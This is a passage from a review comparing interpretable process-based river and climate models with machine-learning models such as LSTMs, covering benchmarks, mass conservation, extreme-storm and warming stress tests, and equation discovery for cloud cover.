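Nearing, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *What Role Does Hydrological Science Play in the Age of Machine Learning?*, concluded from such results that large hydrological datasets contain much more information than hydrologists have turned into theory. An LSTM works only from weather, catchment descriptions and past flows. If it predicts the held-out years better than HBV, those records must have contained useful information that HBV didn't extract. The LSTM's score is therefore a minimum for how well a perfect theory could do with the same data. Nearing and colleagues also inferred that hydrology lacks theories suited to whole catchments, but such theories should exist.

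They also concluded that hydrologists still held "deeply subjective and non-evidence-based preferences" for models built on process understanding. They argued that hydrologists now had to show where that understanding improves predictions.

The benchmarks strongly support the conclusion about information. The charge about preferences is more convincing for the years since LSTMs became more accurate than legible models. In the decades before that, modelers gave up little accuracy by rejecting neural networks.

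Razavi, Hannah and colleagues (2022) defend the older preference in *Coevolution of machine learning and process-based modelling*, although they did not write it as a reply. They separate three uses of a model: predicting the near future, working out the effects of changed conditions, and explaining why a system behaves as it does. They expect machine learning to do well at the first. For the other two they favor process-based models, because correlations learned from past data may fail once someone dams the river or the climate shifts. If they are right, a benchmark on ordinary held-out years measures performance on only the first use. Whether they are right depends on how the models perform outside the range of their training data, which these benchmarks hardly test.

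Nearing and colleagues asked what hydrological theory can add to machine learning. Clark, Thebault and colleagues (2025) responded in *What is the role of machine learning when we want to simulate hydrological processes?* by asking how machine learning can speed up the development of process-based models, for example by helping to estimate parameters. They report "tangible progress in closing the gap" in their conference abstract but give no scores.

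### The cost of conserving water

The gap may have arisen because process-based models must conserve water, so errors in the rainfall data carry through to the predicted flow.

Suppose a mountain catchment receives 500 mm of rain and snow a year, but wind carries some of the snow past the gauge, which records only 350 mm. If 50 mm evaporates, 450 mm reaches the river. A model that conserves the recorded water can't release more than 350 mm a year in the long run, so its river flow will be at least 100 mm too low. Calibration can get the error down to 100 mm only by setting evaporation to zero, which is also wrong. An LSTM can learn that 350 mm at this gauge corresponds to 450 mm in the river.

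In 2021, Hoedt and colleagues built a mass-conserving LSTM to test how much accuracy would be lost. Its cells can store water, pass it to one another or release it, but the network can't create or destroy any. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026) reports that this model came within 0.02 of the ordinary LSTM in median NSE. That gap is at most about a quarter of the 0.08 by which HBV trailed the LSTM in 2019.

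Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process*, used mass-conserving networks to test whether LSTMs outperform conceptual models because they don't have to conserve mass, both for single storms and over several years. Strict conservation reduced skill, and the unconstrained networks learned to correct data errors that varied with place and time, but this accounted for only a small fraction of the difference between LSTMs and conceptual models. A modeler who insists on conservation therefore loses little accuracy, but doesn't gain a readable model, because the cells of a mass-conserving network still have no names.

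A legible model can also correct for missing water, but someone has to add the correction explicitly. Many snow models include a factor that scales up the recorded snowfall. Costa Beck, a spring-fed English stream, carries more water than falls on its catchment because groundwater flows in from beyond the surrounding hills. A conceptual model by Xia scored −4.2 there without terms for water exchanged with neighboring land, and 0.33 with them. A hydrologist can see and question the inflow figure in Xia's model, but an LSTM might make the same correction without anyone noticing.

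### Land-surface models and simple regressions

Climate modelers had a similar surprise in 2015. The land-surface part of a climate model calculates how the ground returns the sun's energy to the air, either by warming the air directly (sensible heat) or by evaporating water (latent heat). In *The Plumbing of Land Surface Models*, Best and colleagues reported a comparison known as PLUMBER, which tested 13 land-surface models at 20 sites where towers measure both flows.

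The organizers fixed the standards in advance, including some older, very simple physical models and a few statistical regressions fitted at other sites. The land-surface models beat the simple physical models. But they lost to a straight-line regression on incoming sunlight alone for sensible heat, and to a regression on sunlight, air temperature and humidity for latent heat. Neither regression used soil moisture or the previous day's weather, which the land-surface models track in detail.

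A year later, Haughton and colleagues tested whether the data or the method of comparison explained the physical models' poor results. The energy flows measured at such towers often fail to add up, which could penalize models that conserve energy, much as bad rain gauges penalize models that conserve water. They found that neither this problem nor the choice of sites, scores or averaging period explained the results. The models calculated the total available energy reasonably well but divided it wrongly between the two flows, and they appeared to share this fault. The researchers could not identify a single cause.

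In PLUMBER, detailed physical land-surface models predicted less well than a straight line fitted to sunlight. Because the line is also easier to read than any of those models, the result isn't a case of giving up accuracy for legibility. A regression can't replace the physical models in a climate model, which also needs soil moisture and runoff. But the result does show that a physically detailed model can fail to use information plainly present in its inputs, as Nearing and colleagues later argued about rivers.

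### Does accuracy require an opaque model?

The statistician Leo Breiman thought that legible models usually predict less accurately. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he criticized statisticians for assuming a simple form for the process behind their data and then trusting conclusions drawn from that form, even when it predicted poorly. He gave a single decision tree, which a person can follow from question to question, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest, which combines many trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Breiman preferred the forest because he thought a model that predicts better gives more reliable information about the process.

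The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejected this trade-off between legibility and accuracy in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. In one of Rudin's examples, a few rules about age, sex and past offenses predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used by American courts. Rudin also argued that people who can read a model notice its mistakes and fix them, so after several rounds of revision it may match the accuracy of a black box.

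This rests on what hydrologists call equifinality, meaning that many different models fit the data well. Beven treated it as a problem, but for Rudin it is a reason to expect that at least one of those models is legible. The argument doesn't guarantee that a legible model exists or establish how much work it would take to find one. Rudin's claim is most plausible for data whose columns already have a meaning, such as age or rainfall, so river flow is a fair place to test it.

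### Xia's three laws

In November 2026 Xia published the best test so far. Xia asked whether a small model that obeys physical laws can match an LSTM given the same inputs, and began with three laws that any model made of a few stores should obey:

1. *Conservation.* The water in a store changes only through flows, and a flow between two stores takes from one exactly what it adds to the other.
2. *Dissipation.* Water moves from higher to lower potential against a resistance, and a store's potential never falls as it fills. This rules out part of the well-known model GR4J, in which a store can draw in outside water faster the fuller it gets.
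3. *Aggregation.* One store stands for many different patches of land, so its outflow should be the average over those patches. Where the total amount of water doesn't determine that average, the model needs some memory of past weather.

The third law is the least familiar. Suppose outflow rises with the fifth power of storage, and two patches of land each hold 100 mm and release 1 mm a day. If 20 mm moves from one to the other, the patch with 120 mm releases 2.49 mm a day and the one with 80 mm releases 0.33 mm. The average outflow rises 41%, to 1.41 mm, although total storage is unchanged. A model with a single store represents both cases identically. Recent rain tends to create such differences between patches, and drainage evens them out, so a variable that tracks recent weather can supply part of the missing information.

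Xia used the laws to derive four permitted ways to improve a model: splitting a store, adding a connection, changing the formula for a flow, or letting some other variable strengthen or weaken a flow. Xia started with CaRT, a simple model with 11 parameters per catchment, and improved it in rounds, each beginning with a pattern in the errors. For example, CaRT predicted too much flow in flat prairie basins. Field studies suggested this was because hollows in the ground have to fill before water spills toward the river, so Xia added a store for the hollows. Each change had to improve predictions in a set of development years, either overall or for some type of catchment without making the overall result worse.

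AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, carried out the loop under Xia's instructions. They could turn an observed error into a trained and tested candidate within hours, so Xia could try many more ideas. Xia guided the search throughout and often redirected the agents based on hydrological knowledge.

The final model, CaRT+, has 11 water stores and three variables that carry no water but influence the flows, such as the wetness of the hillslopes. It has 35 parameters per catchment. Lees and colleagues happen to give the same figure for their British LSTM, which they get by dividing its 23,361 weights by 669 catchments.

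### How close CaRT+ comes

Xia trained all the models on 1989 to 2008 and tested them on 2011 to 2019. A tenth of the catchments stayed out of training altogether. The Australian data played no part in designing CaRT+. The table gives the median NSE:

| Test | Model | Britain | US | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training catchments, single model | HBV | 0.825 | 0.690 | 0.707 |
| | CaRT+ | 0.863 | 0.765 | 0.778 |
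| | LSTM | 0.869 | 0.751 | 0.762 |
| Training catchments, average of 3 | HBV | 0.827 | 0.694 | 0.708 |
| | CaRT+ | 0.866 | 0.774 | 0.784 |
| | LSTM | 0.879 | 0.781 | 0.788 |
| Held-out catchments, single model | HBV | 0.735 | 0.632 | 0.609 |
| | CaRT+ | 0.755 | 0.674 | 0.614 |
| | LSTM | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.692 |

As a single model, CaRT+ is slightly less accurate than the LSTM in Britain and slightly more accurate in the US and Australia. When three copies of each model are averaged, the LSTM is ahead in all three countries, because its copies disagree with one another more than CaRT+'s do and so more of their errors cancel. Anyone who can train one LSTM can train three, so the averages better show how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing CaRT+. When the models are compared catchment by catchment, the LSTM typically leads by about 0.01 in each country. HBV's median score is lower than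 the LSTM's by 0.05 in Britain, 0.09 in the US and 0.08 in Australia, so CaRT+ avoids most of the accuracy loss from using a legible model on these rivers.

The LSTM has a clearer advantage in Australia's dry years, when it scored 0.520 and CaRT+ scored 0.452. CaRT+ still did much better than HBV, the older legible model, which scored 0.025 and predicted about two and a half times the observed flow.

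CaRT+ has a more serious weakness on catchments left out of training. In Britain, CaRT+ and the LSTM are statistically indistinguishable. In the US, CaRT+ also matches the single LSTM in Xia's river-by-river comparison, but it trails the EA-LSTM, and the averaged LSTMs score 0.754 against 0.689 for the averaged CaRT+. In Australia, CaRT+ is clearly behind the LSTM.

Part of the cause is conservation of water. At Castle Creek in South Dakota, much of the water drains into an aquifer, which nothing in the catchment's description indicates. CaRT+ must account for the surplus water and predicts 2.7 times the observed volume, while the LSTM, which doesn't have this constraint, predicts 1.5 times.

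The rest of the problem lies in a component that isn't legible. CaRT+ calculates daily flow without a neural network, but a neural network sets its 35 parameters from the catchment's description. From the layer sizes Xia gives, that network has roughly 40,000 weights, more than the entire British LSTM. A hydrologist can read the parameters but can't see why the network chose them. On a river with flow records, training has fitted the parameters to observations, but on an unmeasured river the network produces a single estimate with no observations to correct it. When Xia slightly altered the catchment descriptions at random and averaged 32 runs, the Australian held-out score rose from 0.614 to 0.708, which removed the deficit against the single LSTM, but the score on the training catchments fell from 0.778 to 0.760.

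The accuracy of CaRT+ also doesn't prove that its parts are right. With 35 parameters, it could easily have the equifinality that worried Beven, and Xia tested it only against river flow. Xia accepts that measurements of soil moisture, groundwater and evaporation are still needed to check its internal quantities. Removing groups of components and retraining the model had different effects in Britain and the US. The components that control quick runoff added 0.006 in Britain but nothing measurable in the US, while those for evaporation added 0.015 in the US and only 0.001 in Britain.

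The accuracy gap between CaRT+ and the best opaque models may be larger. Xia's LSTM received one weather dataset, while the networks that set the record American score of 0.821 received three. The two studies used different years and catchments, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but CaRT+ has no evident way to use three conflicting rain records at once.

For rivers with flow records, Rudin's position now looks better than Breiman's. The physical ideas in CaRT+ all came from earlier work, some from the 1930s, so the main thing hydrologists had lacked was a good way to combine known processes. But the legible model arrived seven years after the LSTM results of 2019, and Xia used the LSTM's score to judge how much information a good model should be able to extract. In between, anyone who needed the most accurate forecast had to use the opaque model.

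## Stress tests of river models outside their training range

The benchmarks scored river models on years much like those used to calibrate them. But an engineer who designs a spillway needs to know what a storm larger than any on record would do, and a water manager may need to predict river flows in a much warmer climate. Razavi and colleagues expected process-based models to do better at such questions. Researchers have since tested this by removing the largest floods from the training data, feeding artificial storms into the models, or raising the temperature. Only the tests with removed floods can be checked against measured river flows.

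### Withholding the largest floods

In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) trained the LSTM and the Sacramento model on the same years of data from 498 American catchments. They used only years in which the river stayed below its five-year flood, the level it has a one-in-five chance of exceeding in any year. Then they tested the models on years with larger floods.

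In the original results, the LSTM predicted flood peaks better than the Sacramento model, whose errors also grew faster as the floods became rarer. Frame and colleagues concluded that hydrologists were wrong to expect neural networks to become unreliable in extreme events.

The difference in how fast the errors grew came from a coding error, which Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) reported in *Corrigendum to “Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events”*. American hydrologists start their year on 1 October, but the code that divided the years used 10 January, so a November flood could end up on the wrong side of the split. In the corrected results, the LSTM still beats the Sacramento model on all nine performance measures for every size of flood, but the two models lose accuracy at a similar rate as floods become rarer.

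A version of the LSTM that conserves water also lost accuracy at about the same rate. Frame and colleagues had expected conservation to help, because an ordinary LSTM doesn't have to account for all the water from an unusually large storm. The US National Water Model now does best on floods rarer than the 25-year level, but the comparison isn't fair, because the model's developers had calibrated it on data that included the large floods, and some of the calibration years were also test years.

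In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 531 catchments. They compared an LSTM, HBV, and a hybrid in which an LSTM sets the parameters of 16 copies of HBV. They trained the models on 9,489 catchment-years without a flood above the five-year level and tested them on 3,429 catchment-years with one.

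Across all test years, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. The LSTM also had slightly smaller errors at flood peaks up to the 25-year level. On rarer floods, the hybrid had slightly smaller errors more often than not, but retraining the models from different random weights changed the errors by more than the difference between the models. For the rarest floods, all three models typically missed the observed peak by nearly 60%.

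The models failed for different reasons. This LSTM could not predict more than 83.9 mm of flow a day, regardless of the weather. The hybrid did better on the rarest floods in the Pacific Northwest, where seven of the ten catchments with the largest errors had floods above the LSTM's limit.

HBV and the hybrid have no such ceiling, but they send all storm water through stores that release it gradually, which flattens the peak of a sudden flood. HBV also has no separate path for water running over the surface. In dry parts of the central United States, where intense storms can produce fast surface runoff, the LSTM did better than the hybrid. In two of the largest floods, the river carried more water than the gauges had recorded as rain, which is a problem for any model that conserves water.

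These results are evidence against the idea that a readable model is safer when a flood is larger than any in its calibration data. The test is harsher than normal practice, since modelers who wanted good flood predictions would not leave out the largest floods on record. But it is equally harsh on HBV, and knowing what each of HBV's stores represented did not improve its predictions of the rarest floods.

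### Rain heavier than any on record

Engineers often design structures for storms that nobody has observed, using statistics to extrapolate from rain gauge records. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, used such storms to test LSTMs trained on 196 Swiss catchments. They chose 201 days of very heavy rain in 25 of the catchments. On those days they replaced the recorded rain with the amount the Swiss weather service expects once in 50, 100 or 300 years and left the rest of the weather unchanged. This test did not require removing known floods from the training data.

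On recorded weather the LSTM was the better model, with a median NSE of 0.84 against 0.79 for a hybrid of the same type as in the American test. It also had a slightly smaller error on the 201 days of heavy rain, before anyone altered them. The artificial storms gave a very different result. The table shows how much the predicted peak flow rose when a one-day storm went from the 50-year level to the 300-year level:

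| Storms | Increase in rain | Increase in flow, LSTM | Increase in flow, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three with the highest predicted flows | 39% | 6% | 51% |
| The highest-flow storm in each of 25 catchments | 43% | 25% | 48% |

Hydrologists generally expect the share of rain that reaches the river to rise in larger storms, or at least to stay the same, because saturated ground can't absorb more water. In the LSTM's predictions, that share fell. The highest flow it predicted was 60 mm a day, for a storm that dropped 304 mm on one catchment in a day. Baste and colleagues then tried 1,000 mm a day for up to five days, which is more rain than any place in Switzerland has recorded in a whole year. The predicted flow did not exceed 60 mm a day. The hybrid reached 144 mm a day in the realistic storms, and its predicted flow kept rising roughly in proportion to the rain.

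Nobody knows how these rivers would respond to such storms, so the test can't show that the hybrid's numbers are right. Its near-proportional response comes from HBV's stores, which release water in proportion to what they hold, and a real catchment may respond more steeply. The LSTM's ceiling, however, conflicts with observations. The network's training data included a flood of 183 mm a day on the Chli Schliere, a stream in central Switzerland, and the network could not have reproduced even half of that.

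### Why the LSTM has a ceiling

The ceiling comes from the last step of the calculation, as Kratzert and colleagues showed in 2024. The network first applies the function tanh to each cell's value $c_j$, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1. It multiplies the result by the output gate $o_j$, which lies between 0 and 1. The predicted flow is a weighted sum over all the cells:

$$Q = b + \sum_j w_j\, o_j \tanh(c_j)$$

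The weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ stay fixed after training, so no cell can add more to the flow than the size of its weight. For example, a network with three cells, weights of 30, 20 and −15, and a constant of 5 could never predict more than 5 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 70 mm a day. The Swiss LSTMs had 64 cells each and an average ceiling of 73 mm a day. The highest flow in the experiments was only 60 mm because reaching the ceiling would require every cell to add as much as it can on the same day, with its output gate fully open.

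The tanh function also flattens the response long before a cell reaches its limit. A cell value of 1 becomes 0.76, 2 becomes 0.96 and 3 becomes 0.995. Once a cell has reached 2, further rain can hardly change what the cell contributes.

Baste and colleagues found that this flattening only partly explained the results. In one-day storms, many cells were still well short of their limits, even with 1,000 mm of rain. The gates also contributed. A gate is a bounded function of the day's weather, and extreme rain can push it close to 0 or 1. In most of the one-day storms, either the input gate kept the new rain out of the cell or the forget gate erased most of what the cell already held.

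The rule for updating a cell also limits how much its value can rise in one day. Each day the network adds the input gate times the candidate value to the cell, and neither can exceed 1. A cell that starts the day at 0 therefore can't exceed 1 by the end of the day, however hard it rains, and can contribute at most 76% of its weight. Over several days a cell can rise further. In three-day storms, more cells came close to their limits, and the LSTM's predictions were nearer to the hybrid's.

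None of this explains why training left the ceiling so low, since larger weights would raise it. Only 66 days in the training data, about 0.01% of the total, had flows above 73 mm. Weights that suited those days might have made predictions worse on the many ordinary ones. Baste and colleagues also suspect errors in the flood measurements and the use of squared error in training, but their experiments couldn't separate these causes. They regard the problem as a fault of training that researchers can probably fix. A larger network and more varied data did help:

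| Network | Ceiling (mm a day) | Highest flow in artificial storms | Highest flow in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 cells, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss and American data | 194 | 110 | 299 |

Even the best of these networks fell far short of the largest flood in its own training data, and its predicted flow still leveled off as rainfall increased. Other remedies helped less. When Baste and colleagues gave the largest errors extra weight in training, the calculated ceiling rose to 101 mm, but the flows in artificial storms did not rise to match, and the median NSE dropped to 0.75. A newer variant of the LSTM, whose input and forget gates have no fixed upper limit, had a lower ceiling of 66 mm. Replacing tanh with a function that doesn't level off made training unstable.

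An LSTM has no readable parts, but anyone with access to its weights can calculate in advance a limit that its predictions cannot exceed. An engineer could therefore rule out the Swiss network for designing a spillway without understanding what any of its cells represents. Predictions can level off below the calculated limit, however, and Baste and colleagues needed experiments to find that the network's stopped at 60 mm. Neither number could be inferred from the network's ordinary score of 0.84.

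### Four degrees warmer

There are no measurements of a river in a future climate, so a warming test needs another standard for judging a model's predictions. In *Assessing the Physical Realism of Deep Learning Hydrologic Model Projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2022) first checked whether models predicted the right direction of change. If the air warms by up to 4 °C and rainfall stays the same, more water should evaporate and less should reach the river. An LSTM trained on 15 Californian catchments often predicted more flow. An LSTM trained on 531 catchments across the United States made this mistake less often, which suggested that more varied training data might solve the problem.

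Wi and Steinschneider's next study, *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections* (2024), also tested the size of the change. It ran three process-based models (HBV, Sacramento and HYMOD) and several LSTMs on 212 catchments around the Great Lakes, with all temperatures raised by 4 °C and rain and sunshine unchanged.

The test relies on potential evaporation, the amount of water that would evaporate if the ground never dried out. Hydrologists can estimate it from temperature and day length alone, or from a formula that also includes the energy from sunlight. The two methods give almost the same answer in the present climate, because warm days tend to be sunny, but they diverge as the climate warms. The temperature method in effect assumes that a warmer day also brings the extra sunshine that used to come with warmth, and earlier research had found that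 it greatly exaggerates drying.

A model that represents evaporation properly should therefore predict a smaller loss of river flow when it receives the energy-based estimate. The process-based models did, with a median loss of 17% to 25% using the temperature method and 6% to 9% using the energy method. The LSTM trained on the Great Lakes predicted a loss of about 20% with either, although potential evaporation was one of its inputs. The LSTM trained on 531 catchments, which used temperature, sunlight and humidity directly, predicted a loss of about 25%. More varied data made it less likely to get the direction wrong, but it still greatly overestimated the size of the loss by this standard.

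Wi and Steinschneider found a likely cause by comparing pairs of American catchments with almost equal rainfall. When one catchment was 4 °C warmer than the other, the warmer one had about 20% less river flow on average, but it also had about 9% more sunlight and about 20% higher potential evaporation. Warming a catchment by 4 °C without extra sunlight raises potential evaporation by only about 11.5%. The LSTM had apparently learned what happens when a catchment is both warmer and sunnier, and applied it to one that was only warmer. The two effects were hard to separate in its training data, where daily temperature and sunlight had a typical correlation of 0.85. Equifinality makes this kind of error possible, because a rule based on temperature and a rule based on sunlight fit the past about equally well.

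Wi and Steinschneider removed most of the excess water loss by adding a small physical constraint to an LSTM that already conserved water. The constraint returns any loss above potential evaporation to the river. Conservation alone had not been enough, but with the constraint the network responded to the two evaporation methods much as the process-based models did. It was still more accurate than those models on rivers left out of training. This shows that correcting one implausible response need not reduce accuracy much. It isn't independent proof that the network's projections are right, because the constraint ties water loss to the same quantity that the test varies.

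### Is the warming test fair?

Daniel Klotz, who worked on both the original river LSTM and the Swiss experiment, titled his review of the 2024 paper "When the rooster crows the sun rises". Wi and Steinschneider replied in October 2023 and revised the paper before publication. The published version acknowledges a serious limitation, which is that raising the temperature while holding sunlight and humidity fixed creates weather unlike anything in the training data. A neural network uses every correlation it finds in that data, so some loss of quality is expected when those correlations no longer hold. A realistic future climate might preserve more of them. The abstract therefore says only that physical constraints "may be necessary".

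This limitation makes the test a weaker guide to how an LSTM would perform under real climate change, but it affects the finding about causes less. A network that can't separate the effect of temperature from that of sunlight will make reliable projections only as long as the two keep changing together as they did in the past. They may well stop doing so, because climate projections show large and consistent increases in temperature but smaller or less certain changes in the other influences on evaporation.

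The results also depend on which inputs are changed. When Wi and Steinschneider also updated the LSTMs' fixed catchment descriptions, such as average temperature and aridity, for the warmer climate, the Great Lakes networks predicted more water in the river at 15% to 40% of the sites, depending on the network and the evaporation method. The network trained on 531 catchments remained stable, which is some evidence that training on varied data helps.

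Another problem is that the test judges the LSTMs against the process-based models. For total flow, the physics of evaporation provides a reasonable independent argument that the smaller loss is more realistic. Other quantities have no such argument, and the process-based models don't always agree with one another. With the energy-based method, HBV and HYMOD mostly predicted higher flows in dry periods under warming, while the Sacramento model typically predicted lower ones. The LSTMs predicted decreases of 15% to 25%, and this test can't show which model is right.

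### Rivers that rise on warm days

An accurate LSTM can respond strangely to brief temperature changes as well as to long-term warming. Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, examined an LSTM in 672 North American catchments where it predicted flow well. They isolated how a brief change in one input, such as temperature, affected the simulated flow over time.

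In over 70% of the catchments fed mainly by rain, a short rise in temperature increased the network's simulated flow, even without rain. Extra warmth should, if anything, dry such a catchment. In snowy catchments, warmth does raise rivers by melting snow, but the network often responded to potential evaporation as if that were driving the melt. Temperature and potential evaporation rise together in spring, so the mistake may hardly affect ordinary predictions.

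Bayati and colleagues suggest several causes, including seasonal patterns that link unrelated quantities, training on snowy and rainy catchments together, and processes missing from the inputs. *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models*, the journal paper on the same work, concludes that such learning can make forecasts less robust in extreme weather and changing climates. The concern is reasonable, but the experiment measured how the network responds to its inputs, not its forecast errors during heat waves. A warm spell may also be a sign of something else, such as an approaching storm system, in which case the response would be useful for prediction even though warmth doesn't cause the flow.

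The result also makes the LSTM's error harder to describe as a simple bias. Under four degrees of permanent warming, the Great Lakes network predicted too little water, while in this experiment the LSTM predicted too much in response to a few warm days. A user couldn't fix both errors by scaling the network's response to temperature up or down.

### Legible models in a changed climate

Process-based models have a mixed record when applied to a new climate. Hydrologists hoped in 1982 that the models' parameters would remain valid from one climate to another, which would give these models a clear advantage here. Wi and Steinschneider cite earlier studies in which models that performed similarly on past data gave widely different projections, and in which the assumption that parameters stay constant did not always hold.

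Tests on contrasting past years, as Klemeš proposed, can be compared with observed flow, but their results conflict. GR4J lost almost no accuracy in France when conditions changed. In the dry Australian years Xia tested, HBV failed badly and even CaRT+ did worse than the LSTM. Behfar and colleagues, however, found that conceptual models did better than neural networks. These tests used different models, regions and scores, so their results can't be combined into an average loss of accuracy for either type of model. None covers a change as large as four degrees of warming.

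The LSTM has often done at least as well as legible models when researchers can compare predictions with measured flow, even on large floods missing from its training data. The clearest results against it come from tests with artificial storms and warming, where researchers mostly judge predictions by physical reasoning. That reasoning can be sound, as it is for the effect of sunlight on evaporation, but it favors models built on the same reasoning.

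The legible models also made an error in the warming test. With the temperature-based estimate of evaporation, they predicted that the river would lose 17% to 25% of its flow, about as much as the LSTMs predicted. Their fit to past flow was nearly the same with either estimate, so calibration would not have exposed the error. It is easier to correct in HBV, where potential evaporation is a named input. A hydrologist who knows that one formula exaggerates drying can replace it with the other. Making the same replacement in the LSTM's inputs barely changed its prediction, and Wi and Steinschneider had to redesign the network to get a different answer.

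## Machine-learned climate models in a warmer world

A climate projection is out-of-distribution by definition, because it describes a climate that nobody has recorded. Most machine-learned atmosphere models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather in which land areas warmed by about 1 °C between 1981 and 2014. Projections often concern two to four times that much warming. Observations will eventually show which models were right, but too late for most decisions, because at the 1981–2014 rate land warms by only about 0.03 °C a year, much less than the natural variation from one year to the next.

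Physical models have to extrapolate too. Their equations for energy and motion will still hold in a warmer world, although their fitted cloud formulas may not. A neural network has no such equations unless someone builds them in. Researchers have therefore tested networks on simulated warm climates, where they can compare the networks' output with a physical model's.

### The first neural parameterizations

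In 2018, two groups each replaced part of a climate model with machine learning and then warmed a simulated planet covered entirely by water.

In *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) trained a neural network on output from a climate model with a small storm model inside every grid column. The network, which had about half a million weights, learned from one simulated year how storms and radiation heat and moisten the air. They then ran the climate model with the network in place of the storm models. The climate model stayed stable for years, and the network did this part of the calculation about 20 times faster than the storm models. The new version reproduced the average climate and the heaviest rainfall much better than a conventional parameterization did. The network also nearly conserved energy, although the training did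 not require this.

When Rasp and colleagues raised the ocean temperature by 4 °C, the network failed to extrapolate. It blurred the main band of tropical rain and produced unrealistic patterns of heating in the lower atmosphere. A network trained only on the warm climate failed near the poles of the original climate, where the air was colder than anything in its training data. But a network trained on half a year from each climate worked in both, and at the temperatures in between.

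In *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018) used a random forest to imitate an existing formula for convection, the rising of warm, moist air. They could run the original formula in any climate to check the forest's output. The forest reproduced average and extreme rainfall in the climate it was trained on, but in a climate 6.5 °C warmer it had no skill within about 25 degrees of the equator.

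A forest trained only on the warm climate, however, worked well in both. As a planet warms, its middle latitudes become more like its old tropics, so the warm climate includes most of the conditions that matter for convection in the cooler one. The reverse isn't true, because the warm planet's tropics are hotter than anywhere on the cooler planet. For a forest trained only on the cooler climate, the new conditions are therefore mostly in the tropics, but its errors there spread to other latitudes when the climate model runs.

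The forest also shows that a model can conserve energy and still be wrong, as it was in the warm tropics. Each of its predictions is an average of training examples. Every example conserves energy and none has negative rainfall, so the averages have the same properties in any climate. But an average can't exceed the largest value that went into it, so the forest's predictions have a ceiling, much like those of the LSTMs in the Swiss storm experiments.

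Adding warm climates to the training data solved the problem in both studies. But those data can only come from another simulation, so a network trained this way inherits that simulation's errors about warming.

### Inputs that change little with warming

In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid the need for warm training data by changing the network's inputs. Air near the ground at 27 °C and 80% relative humidity contains about 18 grams of water vapor per kilogram. At 31 °C and the same relative humidity, it contains about 22 grams, which is close to the most that air at 27 °C can hold. A network that receives humidity in grams per kilogram will therefore get values that were rare or absent in its training data. If it receives relative humidity instead, the input is 80% in both cases.

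They rewrote two other inputs similarly. They replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising plume of air, and adjusted the heat lost through evaporation for how far the air near the surface was from saturation. The table gives mean squared errors for predictions of heating and moistening on a water-covered planet. The warm climate is 8 °C warmer than the cold one.

| Model | Trained on | Error in cold climate | Error in warm climate |
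|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, ordinary inputs | Cold climate | 288 | 759 |
| Neural network, ordinary inputs | Cold climate | 172 | 2,167 |
| Neural network, rewritten inputs | Cold climate | 169 | 422 |
| Neural network, ordinary inputs | Warm climate | 386 | 362 |

(The errors are in watts per square meter, squared.)

Rewriting the inputs did not reduce the network's accuracy in the cold climate, and it removed most of the failure in the warm one, where the network came close to the accuracy of one trained there. With ordinary inputs, the network was much more accurate than linear regression in the cold climate but much less accurate in the warm one. Its error in the warm climate grew as training in the cold one continued, and anyone watching only the cold-climate score would have missed this.

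The network remained as opaque as before. The physical knowledge went into choosing the inputs, which required knowing which quantities would stay nearly constant. The evaporation adjustment, for instance, works less well over land, where evaporation follows different rules. Beucler and colleagues scored the networks only on stored data and didn't run them inside a climate model, where small errors can build up.

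### Short equations for clouds

Another approach is to use machine learning to find a formula that people can read. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (2023), Grundner, Beucler and colleagues looked for one that predicts how much of a climate model's grid cell is cloudy. They took data from simulations with a grid of about 2.5 km and averaged it to the coarser grid of a climate model.

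Their method, symbolic regression, starts with random equations built from operations such as addition and multiplication. A program keeps the equations that are short and fit well, combines and alters them, and repeats the process. From about 600 results, the researchers selected equations that were accurate, readable and consistent with most of seven physical rules. For example, cloud cover must stay between 0 and 100%, and raising humidity must not reduce cloud cover if everything else stays the same. A person can use algebra to check whether an equation follows such rules.

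The equation Grundner and colleagues preferred has 11 adjustable parameters. Its mean squared error was 104, against 31 for the best neural network and 191 for the best polynomial. These correspond to typical errors of about 10, 5.5 and 14 percentage points of cloud cover, so choosing the readable equation over the best network almost doubled the typical error on these data. But when they retuned the schemes for ERA5, the equation adapted better than the other leading schemes, including the networks. Its disadvantage was largest on the kind of data used to train the networks.

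In *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery* (2025), Grundner, Beucler and colleagues then put the equation into ICON, a German climate model, and tuned 24 parameters automatically. Over 20 simulated years, the error in the geographical pattern of cloud cover was 15% lower than in standard ICON tuned by the same method, and 76% lower over the Southern Ocean.

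With the oceans 4 °C warmer, the model ran normally. Cloud tops rose and low clouds became scarcer outside the polar regions, as many physical models and some observations suggest. The researchers call this response physically plausible. They didn't run a neural network for cloud cover in the same warm climate, so the experiment can't show that readability helped the equation work there.

### Whole atmospheres with warmer oceans

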